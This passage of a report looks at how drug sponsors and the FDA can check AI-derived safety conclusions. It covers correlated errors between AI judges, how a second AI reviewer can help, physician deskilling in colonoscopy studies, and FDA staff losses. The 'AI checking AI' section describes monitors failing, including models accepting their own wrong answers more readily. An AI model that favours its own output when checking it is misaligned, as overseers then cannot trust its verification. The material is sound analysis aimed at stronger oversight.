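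A confirmatory experiment comes closest to re-derivation, because it tests the prediction for this molecule using new evidence. The Ames test does this for the software predictions under ICH M7. For the liver model, the researchers could test the molecule in animals or in a small device containing living human liver cells. But the experiment can be wrong too. For example, monkeys tolerated TGN1412 at 500 times the dose that made six men critically ill.

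The confirming evidence may also come from a computer. In September 2026 the FDA issued a rule that replaces many references to "animal" studies in its regulations with "nonclinical" studies, a term that includes cell tests, organ chips and computer models. The rule takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless significant adverse comments lead the FDA to withdraw it, according to National Law Review (2026). Under a related draft guidance from March, the FDA considers which decision a method will support, whether it reflects the relevant human biology, how reliable it is and whether it performs well enough for the purpose. A method may count as part of the evidence even without formal validation. This seems reasonable, but a sponsor that uses one model to confirm another should first check whether both were trained on the same data.

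Monitoring after use can reveal harms that all the earlier tests missed, but only after some patients have suffered them. It also needs something to compare with. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 patients were expected to have liver problems, so the study plan included a comparison group.

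For the liver model, a sponsor would probably want at least a test of the model on known drugs, a laboratory experiment on the molecule and a cautious first trial. A good score on known drugs is a reason to trust the model in general. The experiment and the cautious trial protect the volunteers if the model is wrong about this molecule.

### AI checking AI

A second AI system can check every case within minutes in place of a person, but how much this helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

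If each system misses a share *m* of errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Suppose two systems each miss 40% of errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, *r* is 0 and 16% of errors get past both systems. If *r* is 0.5, the share is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28%. Of every 40 errors the first system misses, the second catches 24 when the misses are independent, but only 12 when *r* is 0.5.

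A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for some tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

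Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a panel of *n* is worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Five smaller models, each given two different prompts, served as ten judges. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4.

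Checkers need to be accurate as well as make different errors from each other. The smaller models' errors had little correlation with those of the leading models, but the smaller models were wrong much more often. The majority vote of a panel with both kinds was right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

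Models are particularly poor at checking their own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. If a model accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers, it would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

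A different model can still be worth using as a reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by an AI model (software code, tutorials and presentation scripts). When the same model reviewed each piece twice in new sessions, it found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than this mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The paper is a single-author preprint, and some records of the original model's reviews are incomplete.

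*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that developers must test a checker on errors the first model made, not on planted ones, because the checker may miss the same errors as the first model. A sponsor could collect these real errors from the cases its physicians re-derive.

Hiring another company to do the checking doesn't guarantee independence. If a sponsor and its contractor license the same model, they can share its blind spots even with different owners, managers and budgets. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how independent their systems' errors are.

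A second AI is probably most useful for helping a company choose which cases its physicians should re-derive. It should work from the original records. A physician re-derives each case on which the two AIs disagree, and the other cases stay in the pool for random sampling. Ordinary software can do some checks more reliably than either AI, such as confirming that the file contains a report for every scan the summary mentions.

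### Whether people will keep the skill

All of this depends on having people who can still reach a conclusion without AI. If physicians mostly approve AI assessments, they get less practice making their own.

The best-known evidence that this can weaken a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths, then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

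Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

The study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so something else may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with 27 years of experience would lose a skill in three months. Even when using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before AI was introduced. That drop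 could have been chance, or the workload or the patients may have changed.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept in a letter to the journal that doctors' performance without AI fell. But they argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to other parts, which is harmful only if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend practising regularly with the AI off and measuring performance separately with and without it. In the same exchange of letters, three members of the Polish team described their study as hypothesis-generating.

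A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI tool. The table gives the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
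|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect could be a habit of waiting for the marker, which disappears once doctors stop using AI. A company that uses AI every day is in the same situation as the Polish doctors, so the Norwegian result is only partly reassuring.

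These studies don't show how fast a safety physician or toxicologist would lose the ability to weigh a complicated file, but the sampling described above would give them practice. If ten physicians share 498 cases a year, each would re-derive about one a week without seeing the AI's answer.

### Training new experts

The Norwegian trial also offers some evidence on whether AI can train people. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors got about the same results after the tool was removed as before they used it. Some of them did few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest gain. The tool was also designed to show them where to look, rather than to teach them.

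Craig Rayner argues for such teaching in his BioCentury commentary. He thinks AI can shorten the roughly 15 years it takes to learn which questions to ask in drug development, as long as companies show junior staff the reasoning and judgement calls behind an answer and don't let them skip the work. Otherwise, he warns, there will be too few juniors to replace today's experts. For example, a trainee could assess an old liver case, compare her reasons with the AI's and then read what happened to the patient. She would see more varied cases in a month than a hospital might send her in a year. The proposal is sensible, but Rayner doesn't cite a trial in which people trained this way did better on their own.

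Companies may also have fewer new staff to train. CIOMS's working group expects drug safety to rely less on teams of professionals as AI takes over some of their tasks, according to RAPS's *International group proposes best practices for AI*. If AI takes over the routine cases first, new staff won't get to work on the kinds of cases their senior colleagues learned from.

### Vacancies at the FDA

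The FDA re-derives some of the sponsors' most important conclusions, but it has lost many of the people who can do this. It said that one-fifth of its review staff left in 2025 (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*). Across the agency, more than 3,000 people left that year. By June 2026, it had secured about 600 of the 2,200 people it wanted to hire (BioSpace, 2026, *FDA hiring 2,200 people to staff up after last year's DOGE cuts*).

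Hiring was still slow in the autumn, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship* (2026). In November the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs, by Bilodeau's count. That count covers many kinds of work, so it doesn't show how many statisticians or liver specialists are missing.

The agency has still kept up most of its output. It made 79 drug decisions in the first half of 2026, compared with 85 a year earlier, and approvals of novel drugs rose from 19 to 26 (BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026)). But these counts don't measure how often reviewers reanalysed the patient data or opened the original records. Reviewers with fewer colleagues and the same deadlines have more reason to rely on AI summaries and less time to check them.

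The agency can fill a vacancy in months, but a new reviewer won't have the experience of the person who left. Its plan to rehire some recently departed staff may therefore help more than hiring the same number of newcomers.
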